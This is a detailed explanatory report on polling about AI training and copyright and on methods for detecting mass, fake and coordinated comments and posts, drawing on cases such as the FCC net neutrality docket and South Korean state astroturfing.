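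The creators' campaign was very good at getting people who already cared to write in, but it doesn't seem to have changed British opinion much. YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024) questioned 5,406 adults two months before the UK consultation opened. When YouGov (2026) asked 9,816 adults the same question in March 2026, the share choosing each of the five answers had changed by no more than four points. Between the two polls, newspapers ran their joint front page, musicians released a near-silent album, and the government received more than 11,000 responses.

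### How much depends on the wording

The CCIA and Cambridge polls could both be accurate, even though they appear to contradict each other. One asked whether AI may learn from online content and the other asked whether companies should pay for it, and a person can say yes to both. Supporters of each side quote the answer they like as if it settled the whole policy.

| Survey | Sponsor | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
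|---|---|---|---|---|
| British voters, 2026 | CCIA | Letting AI learn from "publicly available" content | In favour by 14 points | CCIA |
| British adults | Cambridge University Press & Assessment | Making companies pay for creators' content | 67% for, 9% against | InPublishing |
| US Trump voters, 2025 | Human Artistry Campaign | Permission to train "for-profit" models | 87% for | Hot Air |
| US adults, 2024 | None named | Allowing training on the open internet | 20% for, 44% against | YouGov |

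Wording probably matters a good deal too. CCIA described the content without mentioning that much of it is under copyright, and "learn" makes training sound like reading. In its American question, YouGov described "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data", and more than twice as many people were against as in favour. In its British question, YouGov said that companies scrape content to teach models "how to create similar content", which draws attention to competition with the original artists. The Human Artistry Campaign's reference to exploitation is even harder to disagree with.

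CCIA's poll has a similar question on the other side. A majority said it would be concerning if Britain regulated AI more than other countries did, potentially slowing innovation and driving away companies and investment. Anyone who agrees is partly agreeing that lost investment would be bad, but the two sides dispute whether stricter copyright rules would drive investment away.

These polls can't show exactly how much the wording changed the answers, because they also differ in country, date and who took part. To measure that, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. Any difference too large to be chance would then be due to the wording. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, warns that results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

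Even people with a direct stake want several different things from licensing. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for British writers, surveyed 13,574 of its members. *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, in Publishers Weekly, reports that they were not necessarily opposed to AI training on their work if they had given permission (91%) and were paid fairly (96%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence. So a writer might tell one pollster that she opposes unlicensed training and tell another that she is happy for AI to train on her books, if the second question mentions a fee.

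The artists in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* agreed much more about disclosure than about money. While 81% wanted developers to disclose in detail which images they had used, fewer than a quarter supported any one form of compensation. The most popular answer, at 22%, was no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit. Another 20% would donate their work freely, and 11% wanted a share of the model makers' revenue. If those artists had responded to the UK consultation, many would presumably have chosen a licence in all cases, and the total would not have shown these differences.

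### Comparing the surveys with the consultations

Apart from CCIA's poll, the surveys of the public lean the same way as the consultations, with more people in both Britain and America wanting companies to pay or ask permission than not. In the UK consultation, over 90% of respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources. A University of Maryland survey found that 74% of Americans would require companies to give the government information about how they train certain AI systems, but that information was meant to help with safety tests and audits, and wouldn't necessarily show an illustrator whether a developer had copied her drawings.

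The margin was much wider in the UK consultation than in either survey. In the consultation, 95% of online respondents chose either a licence in all cases or no change to the law, and 3.5% chose one of the two exceptions, a ratio of 27 to 1. In the Cambridge poll, supporters of payment outnumbered opponents by about 7 to 1. In YouGov's American survey, opponents of training on the open internet outnumbered supporters by about 2 to 1 but weren't a majority.

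Much of this gap comes from people with no firm view, who rarely answer consultations. Only 1.5% of the UK's online respondents didn't choose an option, compared with 24% who took neither side in the Cambridge poll and 36% in the American one. Among those who took a side in the Cambridge poll, 88% favoured payment, the same share as favoured licensing in the consultation. The match is partly luck, since the questions were different and a publisher paid for the poll. But it suggests the consultation may have exaggerated how many people care about the issue more than how one-sided their views are. The American survey fits that explanation less well, because 69% of those who took a side opposed training on the open internet, well short of the consultation's 88%.

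A minister could reasonably conclude from these surveys that the British public likes the idea of AI companies paying creators, but not that 88% of it wants a licence in all cases, because none of the surveys offered people the consultation's four options. A pollster could put those options to a random sample, but most people would first need an explanation of what a text and data mining exception is, and the two sides would argue over that explanation. The pollster could avoid this by showing everyone the best short case from each side, in random order, and publishing both texts with the results.

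## How are organised campaigns found in a mass of comments?

Analysts examine the whole set of comments to find out how many came from the same campaign and whether the people named on them exist, because an official can't tell this by reading comments one at a time. They start with quick checks on wording and end with slow checks on people. They remove exact copies, look for near-copies and group the rest by meaning. They then examine when the comments arrived, check names, addresses and email domains, and contact some of the supposed authors.

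The best test of these methods is the docket, or official file of comments, on the 2017 repeal of the US net neutrality rules. Data scientists analysed it before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted, and journalists kept investigating afterwards. New York's attorney general used subpoenas to establish who had sent the comments, so anyone can now check the early analyses against those findings.

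The attorney general's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of about 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million of them, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake*. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, noted that over 9.3 million other fake comments opposed the repeal of the net neutrality rules. One college student sent 7.7 million of those, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021). *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* gives 9.3 million as the number of comments under false identities, but that figure includes only comments in favour of keeping the rules.

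### Exact copies and near-copies

Data scientist Jeff Kao explained in an article for HackerNoon (2017) that he found exact copies by running every comment through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts produce identical codes, so software only has to count the codes. This reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 different texts.

A single extra comma produces a new code, so the next step is to look for texts that are nearly the same. One common method cuts each comment into overlapping sequences of words and measures how many sequences two comments share. The measure is called Jaccard similarity:

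similarity = sequences found in both comments ÷ different sequences found in either

Take two invented comments on AI training:

- A: "AI companies should pay artists before they train on our work."
- B: "AI companies should pay writers before they train on our work."

Each comment has eleven words, which make nine overlapping three-word sequences. In comment A, the first three are "AI companies should", "companies should pay" and "should pay artists". Six sequences appear in both comments. The three that contain "artists" appear only in A, and the three that contain "writers" appear only in B. That makes 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 different sequences, so the similarity is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5.

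Changing one word halved the score because the comments are so short. A 100-word letter has 98 three-word sequences, and changing a word near the middle alters only three of them. The two versions then share 95 of 101 distinct sequences, which gives a similarity of 0.94.

Analysts also have to choose the length of the sequences. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord uses ten-word sequences in *Public Pressure*, because two people rarely write the same ten words in a row by chance. A and B would have no ten-word sequences in common, since every one includes the changed word. Judge-Lord also uses a different score, the percentage of a comment's words that fall within a shared sequence. This helps when someone pastes in a 100-word template and adds 300 words. The Jaccard similarity between the template and the comment would be only 0.23 using ten-word sequences, but all of the template's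 words would still match.

### Where to set the threshold

An analyst then decides how high a score two comments need to count as copies. Two more invented comments show why this is difficult. Someone who heavily rewrote template A might write, "Please make AI firms pay every artist before they train on our work." Someone who never saw the template might write, "AI companies should pay artists."

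| Compared with A | Shared ÷ all sequences | Similarity | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with one word changed | 6 ÷ 12 | 0.50 | Correctly matched | Correctly matched |
| Heavily rewritten template | 4 ÷ 16 | 0.25 | Missed | Correctly matched |
| Independent comment | 3 ÷ 9 | 0.33 | Correctly left out | Wrongly matched |

No threshold classifies all three correctly, because the independent comment scores higher than the rewritten template. Short comments on a narrow question cause this problem most often, since there are few ways to say that AI companies should pay. An analyst can report results at several thresholds and read a sample of the pairs near each one.

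These choices changed the results for the net neutrality docket. The Pew Research Center counted comments as matching if they scored at least 0.95 on a different measure, cosine similarity, according to YubaNet. It classed 6% of comments, about 1.3 million, as unique, according to The Hill's *Study*. The data company Gravwell counted 3,863,929 unique comments, according to Benton Institute's *More Than 80% Of All Net Neutrality Comments Were Sent By Bots*. Kao, who also grouped comments by meaning, found fewer than 800,000. They didn't all use exactly the same data, but they plainly defined "unique" differently.

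### Grouping by meaning

Matching word sequences fails when an organiser replaces words throughout a letter, which a mail merge can do automatically. Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) gives the example of a letter with six blanks, which have three, two, four, five, three and four possible wordings. Together they produce 1,440 versions of the letter.

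Kao got round this with software that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar ways. Averaging the numbers for all the words in a comment gives the comment a position, which barely changes when synonyms are swapped in. A clustering program then grouped comments that were close together and set aside those far from any group.

One group contained 1.3 million comments in favour of repeal, almost all worded differently. Kao lined up their sentences and found the same structure in each, with a fixed set of interchangeable phrases at every point. Similar meaning is a reason to look for a common template, but it doesn't show that one exists. "AI companies should pay artists" and "tech firms ought to compensate illustrators" would also lie close together, though their authors may have written them independently.

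People still have to read some of the comments. Judge-Lord's *Iterative Hand-Coding and Computational Text Analysis* (2024) recommends using software to pick out texts that represent many others, along with unusual ones, for people to classify.

### When the comments arrived

More than 75,000 comments reached the FCC at the same moment on nine occasions, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many*. On at least five occasions, more than 24,000 identical comments arrived within one second.

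People typing separately would not produce that pattern, but an organisation that had spent weeks collecting genuine signatures could, because the FCC accepted bulk uploads. Slower surges can be genuine too. When the comedian John Oliver asked his television audience to write in, so many did that the FCC's website crashed.

The timing of comments is better evidence that they are connected than that they are improper. If thousands of differently worded comments arrive in one batch, an analyst can ask who uploaded it. The FCC kept records of bulk uploads, and journalists obtained them.

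### Names, addresses and email domains

BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* describes nearly 8 million identical one-sentence comments in favour of net neutrality, all with email addresses from FakeMailGenerator.com. Many gave plausible names but listed streets that don't exist in the cities given. The student almost certainly submitted these comments.

A disposable email address is weak evidence on its own, because people also use one to avoid spam. Pew found that 57% of the comments had either a temporary email address or one that appeared more than once, but members of a household may share an address. A street that doesn't exist is stronger evidence, because it is much harder to explain innocently.

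BuzzFeed News also examined 1.9 million comments that a political consultancy, Media Bridge, had uploaded for the industry's side. It checked large samples of their email addresses against a database of data breaches and found that 94% had appeared in one breach, of a company called Modern Business Solutions. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate was a sign of validity, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere.

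The journalists' comparison with other major uploaders weakens that objection, because no more than 50% of any other uploader's comments matched that breach. In a random sample of 100 comments from the batch, the names and street addresses also matched the breached records, including an address with underscores instead of spaces. The details for "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, matched too. Nearly all of the remaining 6% of the batch appeared to reuse details from comments on a 2016 proposal about cable television boxes.

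### Asking the supposed authors

Some of the people named could not have written the comments. Annie Reeves, from Alaska, had died more than a year before a comment appeared in her name. BuzzFeed News also contacted several politicians who said they had not written the comments attributed to them.

The same reporters describe a simpler check in South Carolina, where legislators received many emails in 2018 about the sale of an energy company. Gary Simrill, the House majority leader, noticed one from a close friend and called him, but the friend had not sent it. Simrill then asked his Republican colleagues, and none could find a constituent who had sent one.

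Politicians and friends are not a random sample, however, so an analyst who wants to estimate how much of a batch is genuine should draw names at random. If she reaches n people and none of them agreed to comment, she can be about 95% confident that the genuine share is below roughly 3 ÷ n, or 3% for 100 people.

This works only if the people she reaches resemble those she doesn't, and if they remember correctly. Someone who clicked on a petition months ago may have forgotten it. Contacting a second sample, from a campaign with reliable signature records, would show how often genuine signers forget.

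### What the subpoenas added

The attorney general's investigators' findings closely matched the journalists' account of the Media Bridge batch. An advertising company, which BuzzFeed News had identified two years earlier as LCX Digital, had claimed that its ads persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign, but none of them had. According to BuzzFeed News, the company had copied about 1.4 million identities from the data breach and reused about 100,000 from an earlier FCC proceeding.

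| Subject | What analysts inferred from the docket | What the attorney general established |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with swapped synonyms | Kao: 1.3 million, all from one fake campaign | Part of a batch for which nobody had given consent |
| All fakes from the industry's campaign | Kao: possibly several million | More than 8.5 million |
| Identical sentence supporting net neutrality | Suspicious email domains and addresses | 7.7 million from one student |
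| Who paid for the fakes favouring repeal | Not visible in the comments' wording | Broadband for America, an industry group |

Kao was right about the 1.3 million comments he confidently called fake, a figure he presented as a minimum, but they made up only about 15% of the industry campaign's fakes and 7% of all fakes. Gravwell did worse because it treated repetition as a sign of bots. Its analysts thought almost all the automated comments opposed net neutrality, but more than half of the fakes supported it.

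The subpoenas also reached people who never appear in a docket. Broadband for America had hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired the advertising firm. The investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three other suppliers agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that LCX and two more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023.

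### What the unduplicated comments said

Kao read a random sample of 1,000 of the roughly 800,000 comments that matched no campaign. Only three clearly favoured repeal, which puts support for keeping the rules at 99.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.1% to 99.9%. Gravwell's figure was over 95%. Kao disclosed that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who supported net neutrality, and published his data and code so others could check the result.

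Ryan Singel used the same 800,000 comments for Stanford CIS's *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) and also found overwhelming support for the rules. Singel had opposed the repeal (Education Week, 2018). He acknowledged that many of the repeated comments came from real people using form letters.

If about 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, roughly 4 million were apparently genuine. At most 800,000 of those were unique, so most of them used supplied wording. An analyst who discards every templated comment would discard those apparently genuine ones too. *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017), by the campaign group Fight for the Future, similarly objected that Pew's study conflated legitimate advocacy with fraud.

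The unique comments were not necessarily spontaneous either, since some people may have written them because John Oliver asked them to. The 99.7% describes only people who cared enough to write their own comment, so it does not measure American opinion, just as the UK consultation's 88% does not measure British opinion.

### Shared wording, an organiser and a forged identity

Much of the confusion about the docket came from treating shared wording, organisation and forged identity as the same finding. Shared wording shows that comments have a common source. Organisation means that someone arranged for people to comment, with or without a template. A forged identity means that the person named did not agree to the comment or does not exist. These cases show that each finding needs its own evidence.

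| Case | Shared wording? | Organiser? | Forged identities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form letter from a membership group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payday lender's customers, 2016 | Little | Yes | None reported |
| Industry's synonym-swapping comments, 2017 | Disguised | Yes | Yes, mostly stolen |
| Student's comments, 2017 | Yes | One person acting alone | Yes, invented |

The payday lender Axcess Financial had shop staff collect customers' handwritten comments against a proposed limit on loans. *Public Pressure* links these comments partly through matching text in the headers and footers of the forms. Many customers seem to have learned little about the proposal beyond a warning that their shop might close. They were real people, but Judge-Lord would call the campaign astroturf to the extent that it depended on deceiving them.

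By the same reasoning, a count of templates such as the UK government's is evidence of shared wording and probably of an organiser, but not of forgery.

### Who runs comment campaigns

*Public Pressure* covers 58 million comments posted from 2005 to 2020 on Regulations.gov, the US government's main site for comments on federal rules. Judge-Lord treats a ten-word sequence that appears in at least 100 comments as a sign of a campaign. Campaigns targeted only 816 of more than 42,000 dockets open for comment, but those dockets received 99% of the comments.

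In a sample that researchers classified by hand, coalitions pursuing broad public causes ran 183 campaigns and coalitions pursuing private interests ran 61. The public-interest campaigns also drew about four times as many comments each. Judge-Lord concludes that astroturf is rare. But the data leave out the largest known case, the FCC docket, because it was not on Regulations.gov, and matching text cannot detect comments filed under stolen names. The conclusion is therefore more reliable about who organises campaigns than about how often they forge comments.

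In *Where's the Spam?* (2019), Steven Balla and colleagues define mass comment campaigns as identical or near-identical comments sponsored by an organisation and submitted by its members and supporters. They expected campaigns by regulated industries to contain more substance than those by groups such as environmental advocates. In another study, of 1,049 campaigns during 22 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings, they found that the agency cited form letters less often than comments by lawyers and other professionals, and that the letters were less associated with changes in policy.

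That study counts nearly 50 campaigns per rule, whereas Judge-Lord says that more than two or three coalitions rarely run campaigns on the same rule. The counts differ partly because the two define a campaign differently. If twenty environmental groups send their members similar letters, Balla's team counts twenty campaigns and Judge-Lord counts one. A comparison of developers' and rights holders' campaigns would have to use the same unit for both.

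### What agencies should do with the comments

Balla also worked on *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference then adopted recommendations that deal separately with mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments attributed to people who did not submit them (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2021).

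For mass comments, the recommendations suggest that agencies group copies with software and invite organisers to send one letter with many signatures. An agency may publish a single example of identical comments, but any total it reports should include the copies. Agencies should label computer-generated comments where they can identify them. People whose names appear on comments they did not send should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. The recommendations take no position on how much weight the number of comments deserves.

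*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concludes that such comments were not a crisis for American regulation, partly because its authors knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. That is reassuring where officials base decisions on arguments and evidence, but less so where a government publishes the percentage of responses favouring each option, as Britain did on AI and copyright, because forged comments would directly change those percentages.

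### Applying the methods to AI and copyright

NITRD doesn't state how many duplicates it removed from the responses on the White House's AI Action Plan, so nobody can use the published file to calculate what share of the responses came from templates. An analyst would need the original submissions, or at least a count of the copies. The Administrative Conference recommends that agencies report this count in rulemakings.

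The U.S. Copyright Office's docket is small enough to compare every comment with every other. Its 10,371 comments make about 54 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle. The FCC's 22 million comments make about 242 trillion pairs, so Kao needed shortcuts. An analyst of the Copyright Office's docket could start with the template letters that creators' groups and technology associations sent their supporters, search for each one, and apply the same threshold for a match to both sides.

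In August 2025 the US government disabled the tool that let organisations submit supporters' comments to Regulations.gov through their own websites, according to Elizabeth Skerry of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had used it. The tool had also helped agencies manage large volumes of comments from identifiable organisations. Supporters may still paste in the same letter, but agencies may now find it harder to tell which organisation asked them to.

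## How is coordination detected on social media, and when is it mistaken?

A government consultation collects its comments in one file, but social media posts are scattered across millions of accounts. A campaign may also consist entirely of reposts and links, with no original wording to compare. Researchers therefore look for accounts that do the same thing at nearly the same time, more often than independent people would.

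### Building a coordination network

Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers on the subject. The most common approach has four steps:

1. Choose which accounts to examine and a trace to look for, such as sharing the same link, image or post.
2. Connect two accounts when they leave the same trace, usually within a set time, and strengthen the connection each time it happens.
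3. Discount popular items and discard weak connections.
4. Extract the groups of accounts that remain closely connected.

Two accounts can be connected in this network even if neither follows or has replied to the other, so the method can find links that the accounts' owners have hidden.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are posting about AI training and an analyst examines five of them. Half of the 1,000 shared a newspaper story, and only ten shared each of three other links. One way to discount the popular story is to give each item a weight:

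weight = log₁₀(all accounts ÷ accounts that shared the item)

The story gets log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 500) = 0.3, and each of the other links gets log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 10) = 2.

| Account | News story (0.3) | Petition (2) | Blog post (2) | Video (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00:05 | 14:10:00 | 16:30:10 | 18:05:00 |
| B | 12:00:40 | 14:10:20 | 16:30:15 | 18:05:30 |
| C | 12:00:30 | 14:10:45 | 16:30:50 | – |
| D | 12:00:50 | 17:45:00 | – | – |
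| E | 15:20:00 | – | – | 21:00:00 |

With a one-minute window, A and B match on all four items and score 6.3. C matches each of them on three items and scores 4.3 with each. D matches A, B and C only on the news story and scores 0.3 with each, while E matches nobody. A, B and C form a group if the analyst discards connections that score below 2.

With a one-day window, D also matches A, B and C on the petition, and E matches A and B on the video. Those connections score 2.3, so all five accounts now form one group, although nobody has posted anything new.

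Even the tight group of three accounts could be one person running them all, three employees of a lobbying firm following a schedule, or three illustrators who opened the same message from their union.

### From suspicious topics to suspicious groups

Before a special election in Massachusetts, nine fake accounts sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared one candidate. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010) describes Truthy, a system built to catch similar campaigns before that year's US midterm elections. Truthy tracked how each hashtag, link, username or phrase spread between accounts, and classified it as legitimate or astroturf.

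Truthy agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of 366 examples. But the reviewers had labelled 305 of them legitimate, so labelling every example legitimate would have achieved 83% agreement. Truthy missed 16 of the 61 suspicious examples, and 11 of the 56 it flagged were legitimate. The researchers also report 96.4% accuracy after resampling the data to balance the two classes, but that test probably included copies of examples Truthy had been trained on.

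In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general method for finding groups of coordinated accounts without labelled examples. They tested it on five kinds of trace that accounts leave on Twitter, such as the images they post. Matching images from the 2019 Hong Kong protests revealed three clusters totalling 315 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. In two of the three cases where the researchers could run a bot detector, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a search for bots would have missed them.

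In the researchers' data from one day in October 2018, the largest cluster of accounts with matching hashtags had 404 members. An app called Backfire Trump had used these accounts to post calls for stricter gun control. The coordination was real, but the accounts' owners had presumably agreed to it when they signed up for the app.

The researchers checked some of their results by manually inspecting flagged accounts. This measures precision, the share of flagged accounts that were coordinated, but not recall, the share of all coordinated accounts that the method found. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the coordinated accounts.

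### The South Korean court's list

A court case in South Korea supplied such a list, though probably an incomplete one. Before the presidential election of December 2012, agents of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. An opposition politician found one agent in an off-site office. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors recovered account names and passwords from agents' emails.

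Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, found 702 of the listed accounts, with about 195,000 posts, in a 10% sample of Twitter posts from June to December 2012. The agents tweeted mostly during office hours, while ordinary users were busiest in the evenings and at weekends. Agents also posted the same original messages from several accounts, more than half the time in the same second. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2017), in *How to Manipulate Social Media*, had already found that groups of accounts with similar habits corresponded to several agents named in the court documents.

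The agents had to report how many tweets they sent and how many followers they gained, but their supervisors don't seem to have rewarded convincing personas. Copying a message into several accounts was the easiest way to meet the target. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an employer can count a worker's output more easily than judge its quality. The researchers expected other paid campaigns to leave similar traces for the same reason.

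They then searched for agents' accounts that the court had not listed. One network of accounts that repeatedly posted identical messages within a minute of each other contained 68 listed accounts and 662 others. This search and two others based on reposts produced 834 suspects, although the article's introduction gives the number as 921.

The NIS shut down its accounts after the discovery, which allows a rough check. When the researchers looked later, 40.1% of a random sample of accounts were still active, compared with 0.5% of the listed NIS accounts and 7.7% of the 662 suspects. If the suspects were a mixture of agents and ordinary users, the share of ordinary users, called x here, has to satisfy:

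0.5 × (1 − x) + 40.1 × x = 7.7

That gives x = 0.18, or about 120 wrongly suspected accounts. The true number may be higher. Twitter had suspended 17.9% of these suspects but only 2% of the listed accounts, so some of the suspects may have been spammers with no connection to the NIS.

The known and suspected accounts had only a limited impact on political discussion on Twitter, so a campaign can be proven to exist without having had much influence.

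### The same test in other countries

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers, applied the method to campaigns that Twitter had exposed. It flagged accounts that posted the same text within a minute of each other, or that reposted the same messages within a minute at least ten times. In campaigns with more than 50,000 tweets, this caught 74% of the accounts on average. For the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency aimed at Americans, it caught over 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of a comparison group of similarly active American users.

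A test that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary users can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 500 paid accounts join a debate among 100,000 ordinary users, and the test catches 80% of the paid accounts. It would flag 400 paid accounts and 1,000 ordinary ones, so about 71% of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary users.

The 74% may also overstate how well the method works. If Twitter used similar techniques to find the campaigns, its lists would leave out campaigns that avoided leaving the traces these techniques detect. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the Korean list as a safeguard, because it came from the agents' computers.

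They also tested a German campaign that they considered genuine, in which people posted personal messages encouraging others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants showed no more coordination than random users. This suggests that a genuine campaign is unlikely to be flagged when supporters write their own posts, but the risk may be higher when a union gives its members a text and a time to post it.

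### Groups that openly act together

Fans, unions, activists and artists' groups often arrange to post together, and software can mistake them for covert campaigns. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) measured this error in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. They trained a program on the coordination patterns of state-linked campaigns and of legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and a random set of users. They then tested whether it could identify which kind of group had produced a new week of activity.

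| What the program had to recognise | State campaigns : legitimate groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns it had seen before | 5 : 15 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| New campaigns | 5 : 15 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| New campaigns | 2 : 18 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The program was excellent at recognising familiar campaigns. When the campaigns were new and state campaigns made up only a tenth of the groups, about seven in ten of the groups it flagged were not state campaigns. It wrongly flagged members of Congress as a state campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address, and British MPs around Remembrance Sunday.

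Schoch and colleagues object that politicians are a poor comparison group, because staff often run their accounts and covert campaigns imitate ordinary citizens. This is a fair criticism of a test for fake citizens, but staff also run the accounts of trade associations, record labels and technology companies, so politicians may be the more relevant comparison in a dispute between lobbies. If newspapers and musicians all posted the "Make It Fair" cover on the day it appeared in print, a search for matching images would have connected them, though none of them was hiding anything.

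Platforms have struggled with the same distinction. In 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised, without using fake accounts, to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally they didn't plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks that use fake accounts to mislead people.

### Coordination as a matter of degree

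Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, argue against dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated ones. They collected 11 million tweets about the election and gradually raised the cut-off for counting accounts as connected, to see which communities stayed together. They found some coordination in every community, and it was strongest among small groups of activists and political antagonists. On this evidence, some coordination among illustrators would be normal, and a researcher who finds it should report how strong it is compared with that in other political groups.

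A single cut-off is also unreliable because the results depend heavily on the settings. Weber and Neumann (2020), in *Who's in the Gang?*, searched for coordinated reposting among 20,563 accounts that discussed an Australian regional election. They flagged 633 accounts with a 15-minute window and 815 with a one-day window, but only 100 accounts appeared on both lists. With the same 15-minute window, one alternative method of extracting groups flagged 1,041 accounts and another flagged 85. An analyst who wanted to embarrass one side could try several settings and publish the result most damaging to it.

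Reading the posts doesn't always show whether they were coordinated. After the 2020 US election, dozens of accounts posted nearly the same story about divorcing a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving away. Weber and Neumann (2021) say in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* that it is unclear whether this was a deliberate operation or a joke that people copied.

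Mannocci and colleagues write in the final version of their survey, published in 2026, that the field still has no agreed definition of coordination and no standard null model for calculating how often accounts would match by chance.

One recent study, *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), does compare its results with chance. It examined 4.43 billion reposts on X from April 2025 to March 2026, focusing on users who undo a repost and then repost the same message, which puts it back in their followers' timelines. To measure coordination, the researchers counted how often two accounts first reposted the same messages within 60 seconds of each other, and compared this with how often they estimated independent accounts would do so. They treated coordination as a matter of degree. They then checked the content, because behaviour alone could not distinguish between spam, political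 manipulation and an enthusiastic individual. Most of the repeat reposting by organised groups promoted Chinese-script posts that appeared to be mainly commercial spam.

### What the available data leave out

Toya and colleagues could see only posts with at least 1,000 reactions and the responses to them, so a campaign by a few hundred illustrators, or by a small developer's supporters, could be missing entirely. They also didn't know how many followers an account had or how many people saw a post, so they had to estimate each account's reach from the reactions that followed its earlier reposts.

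Sampling also hides coordination. Keller and colleagues had only about one in ten tweets. If each tweet has an independent 10% chance of being sampled, there is only a 1% chance that the sample includes both tweets in a matching pair. Two accounts that posted 100 identical messages together would show one match on average, and the researchers ignored pairs of accounts with only one match. Finding no coordination in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

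Researchers who rely on platforms' lists of exposed campaigns also depend on each company's rules. Google and Twitter reported removing accounts from Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against the Hong Kong protests. Reddit saw low-quality, one-sided posts from the same campaign but did not consider them a breach of its rules. Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from Twitter, and Schoch and colleagues say they could not test other platforms because data was hard to get.

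### Who paid, and who believed it

Timing and shared links can't identify a sponsor. Keller and colleagues could name the NIS because prosecutors had the agents' emails, but the same pattern of posts could have come from a political party or a group of volunteers. A coordination network also can't show that nobody was paid, because an influencer who takes a company's money but writes her own post and chooses when to publish it may not match any other account.

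The network doesn't show what people believe either. Keller and colleagues note that genuine believers may join an astroturfing campaign, and that a paid agent may agree with what she posts.

None of these detection studies tested its method on the online debate over AI and copyright, so their error rates may not hold there. A researcher could start with campaigns whose organisers are known, such as "Make It Fair" and "Generate and Create", and measure how closely their supporters' posts match. She could then look for accounts on either side whose posts match much more closely than those supporters' do, using the same traces, time window and cut-off throughout.

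## How is hidden sponsorship uncovered?

Matching wording and timing can suggest that several people or groups share an organiser, but they rarely show who paid. To find out, investigators look for traces of the payment in tax returns, advertising records, tracked links and court papers. Most of these traces lead only to an intermediary, such as a marketing firm, rather than to the funder.

### What each kind of record can prove

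American non-profits generally don't have to name their donors, but a company's charitable foundation has to list its grants in a yearly tax return that anyone can read. An investigator who wants to know whether a company supports a charity should therefore start with the foundation's return, not the charity's. The foundation's return doesn't include gifts that the company makes directly or gifts from its executives.

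A group's legal form affects how much the public can learn about its donors. Build American AI is a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend without limit on elections but must disclose its donors. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the super PAC planned to spend on the 2026 congressional races, while Build American AI would advertise the industry's legislative agenda, especially federal regulation in place of state laws. The public can learn that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to the super PAC, but has no comparable list of donors to the non-profit.

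Advertising archives show who bought an advertisement. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), the investigative outlet Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Google's archive lists Think Big as the buyer of the Utah advertisement. Few viewers would connect that name with AI, so an investigator still has to look up Think Big's donors.

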